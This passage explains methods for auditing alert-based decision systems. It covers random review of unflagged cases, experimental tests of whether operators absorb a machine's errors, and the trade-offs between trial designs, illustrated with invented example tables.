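If the review finds no problems, the organisation can still calculate an upper limit on the share of unflagged cases that have one. If that share is *p*, the probability that *n* random unflagged cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*. So if 300 random cases are all clean, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged cases have a problem.

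Even if fewer than 1% of unflagged cases are problems, the machine can miss many problems. In group A, 1% of the unflagged cases would be about 9 problems, compared with the 40 the machine caught, so it could be missing nearly a fifth of the group's problems. The limit also applies only to the population the sample represents. If 30 of the 300 cases came from one small group, the limit for that group would be about 10%.

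The rule assumes that reviewers recognise every problem, which is doubtful if they have absorbed the machine's pattern. If they recognise only two-thirds of the problems the machine misses, the limit for 300 apparently clean cases is 1.5%. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend hiding the machine's verdict from reviewers. Hiding it prevents deference but not carry-over, so some reviewers should be people who have never worked with the machine.

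Random review takes a lot of work per problem found when problems are rare. In the example, the organisation would check about 177 unflagged cases in the two groups to find around two problems, whereas checking 232 flagged cases would find 80. Random review can also be intrusive. A hospital can reread old scans without disturbing anyone, but a police force that stopped people at random would bother many who had done nothing wrong. Police may have to rely on outside estimates instead, such as surveys of crime victims.

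Operators might benefit from reviewing some of the random cases themselves and learning the outcomes. They would see the ordinary cases that alerts leave out, and their threshold for calling a case a problem should become stricter, as happened in Wolfe's skin-lesion experiment after blocks with few melanomas. But they might then miss more real problems in the flagged queue.

### A test for carry-over

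An organisation can test whether its operators have absorbed a machine's errors, preferably starting before it introduces the machine.

1. All operators judge a set of past cases whose true outcomes are known from a source independent of the machine.
2. The organisation randomly chooses which operators will get alerts. The others do the same work without them.
3. After some months, it hides the alerts from everybody. The machine keeps running in the background and records what it would have flagged.
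4. Operators judge a new set of similar cases straight away and another set weeks or months later, with the alerts still hidden.
5. Analysts separate the cases that the machine gets wrong from equally difficult ones that it gets right, and check whether people's errors go in the machine's direction.

The table shows invented error rates for the operators in such a test.

| Operators and cases | Before alerts | After removal | Change |
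|---|---|---|---|
| Had alerts, cases the machine gets wrong | 10% | 24% | +14 points |
| Had alerts, cases the machine gets right | 10% | 13% | +3 points |
| Never had alerts, cases the machine gets wrong | 10% | 9% | −1 point |
| Never had alerts, cases the machine gets right | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

The operators without alerts improved slightly with practice, so the alerts raised errors by 15 points on cases that the machine gets wrong and by 4 points on the others. The 4 points suggest a general loss of skill. The remaining 11 suggest that operators absorbed the machine's bias, if their errors go in the same direction as the machine's. Repeating the comparison at the delayed test would show whether either effect had faded.

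To test for suspicion of a particular group, analysts can use the method from Adam and colleagues and show different operators the same case with only the person's group changed. If responses to the two versions differ more among operators who had skewed alerts than among operators who never had alerts, the alerts have probably affected the first set's view of the group.

The number of operators limits what the test can detect. If operators vary as much as the people in Vicente and Matute's second 2023 experiment, detecting the 13-point gap found there with 80% probability would take about 55 operators per group. Detecting a gap half as large would take about 220 per group. Measuring each person beforehand can reduce these numbers, but many organisations would still need to pool their results.

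Wang and Baiocchi propose a fuller design that also shows how the machine's effect changes during use. At any given time, the design compares operators with different histories, as in this invented example.

| Operator's history | Errors on cases the machine gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Never had alerts | 10% |
| First alert today | 25% |
| Alerts all along, still on | 35% |
| Alerts all along, off today | 20% |

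The immediate effect of the alerts is to add 15 percentage points of error (25% minus 10%). The habituation effect, which comes from repeated use, adds another 10 (35% minus 25%). Together they make up the global effect of 25 points, the difference between always and never having alerts. The skilling effect is 10 points (20% minus 10%), and measuring it requires operators who have just lost their alerts.

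In their stepped double wedge design, Wang and Baiocchi randomly assign operators to all four histories. Some have the machine throughout, some never have it, some start without it and get it at staggered times, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered times. Operators who lose the machine do not get it back, so their later judgments could also show how long any carry-over lasts.

Many trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether to show the machine's advice. Operators then judge the "unaided" cases shortly after seeing advice on others, so any carry-over affects the cases meant for comparison. The method can be misleading even without carry-over. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and long, constant use makes operators 20 percentage points more likely to agree with its advice. Operators who see advice on only half the cases get half that exposure. By Wang and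 Baiocchi's formula, a long trial would then understate the machine's benefit to accuracy by 8 percentage points.

The staggered design splits operators into many small groups, which makes its estimates less precise. In one set of simulations, it needed more than about 175 operators to estimate the global effect more accurately than case-by-case assignment when repeated use had a strong influence, and more than about 3,600 when the influence was weak. An organisation that only wants to measure carry-over would do better with two large groups and a single date for hiding the alerts.

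Hiding alerts from working operators can also put people at risk if the machine detects problems that the operators would miss. Someone outside the test could watch the hidden alerts and step in in urgent cases, or the organisation could test operators only on past cases. Operators who have used the machine may also influence colleagues who never had it, which would make carry-over look smaller than it is. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites instead of individuals when this is likely, but the test then needs enough sites as well as enough operators.
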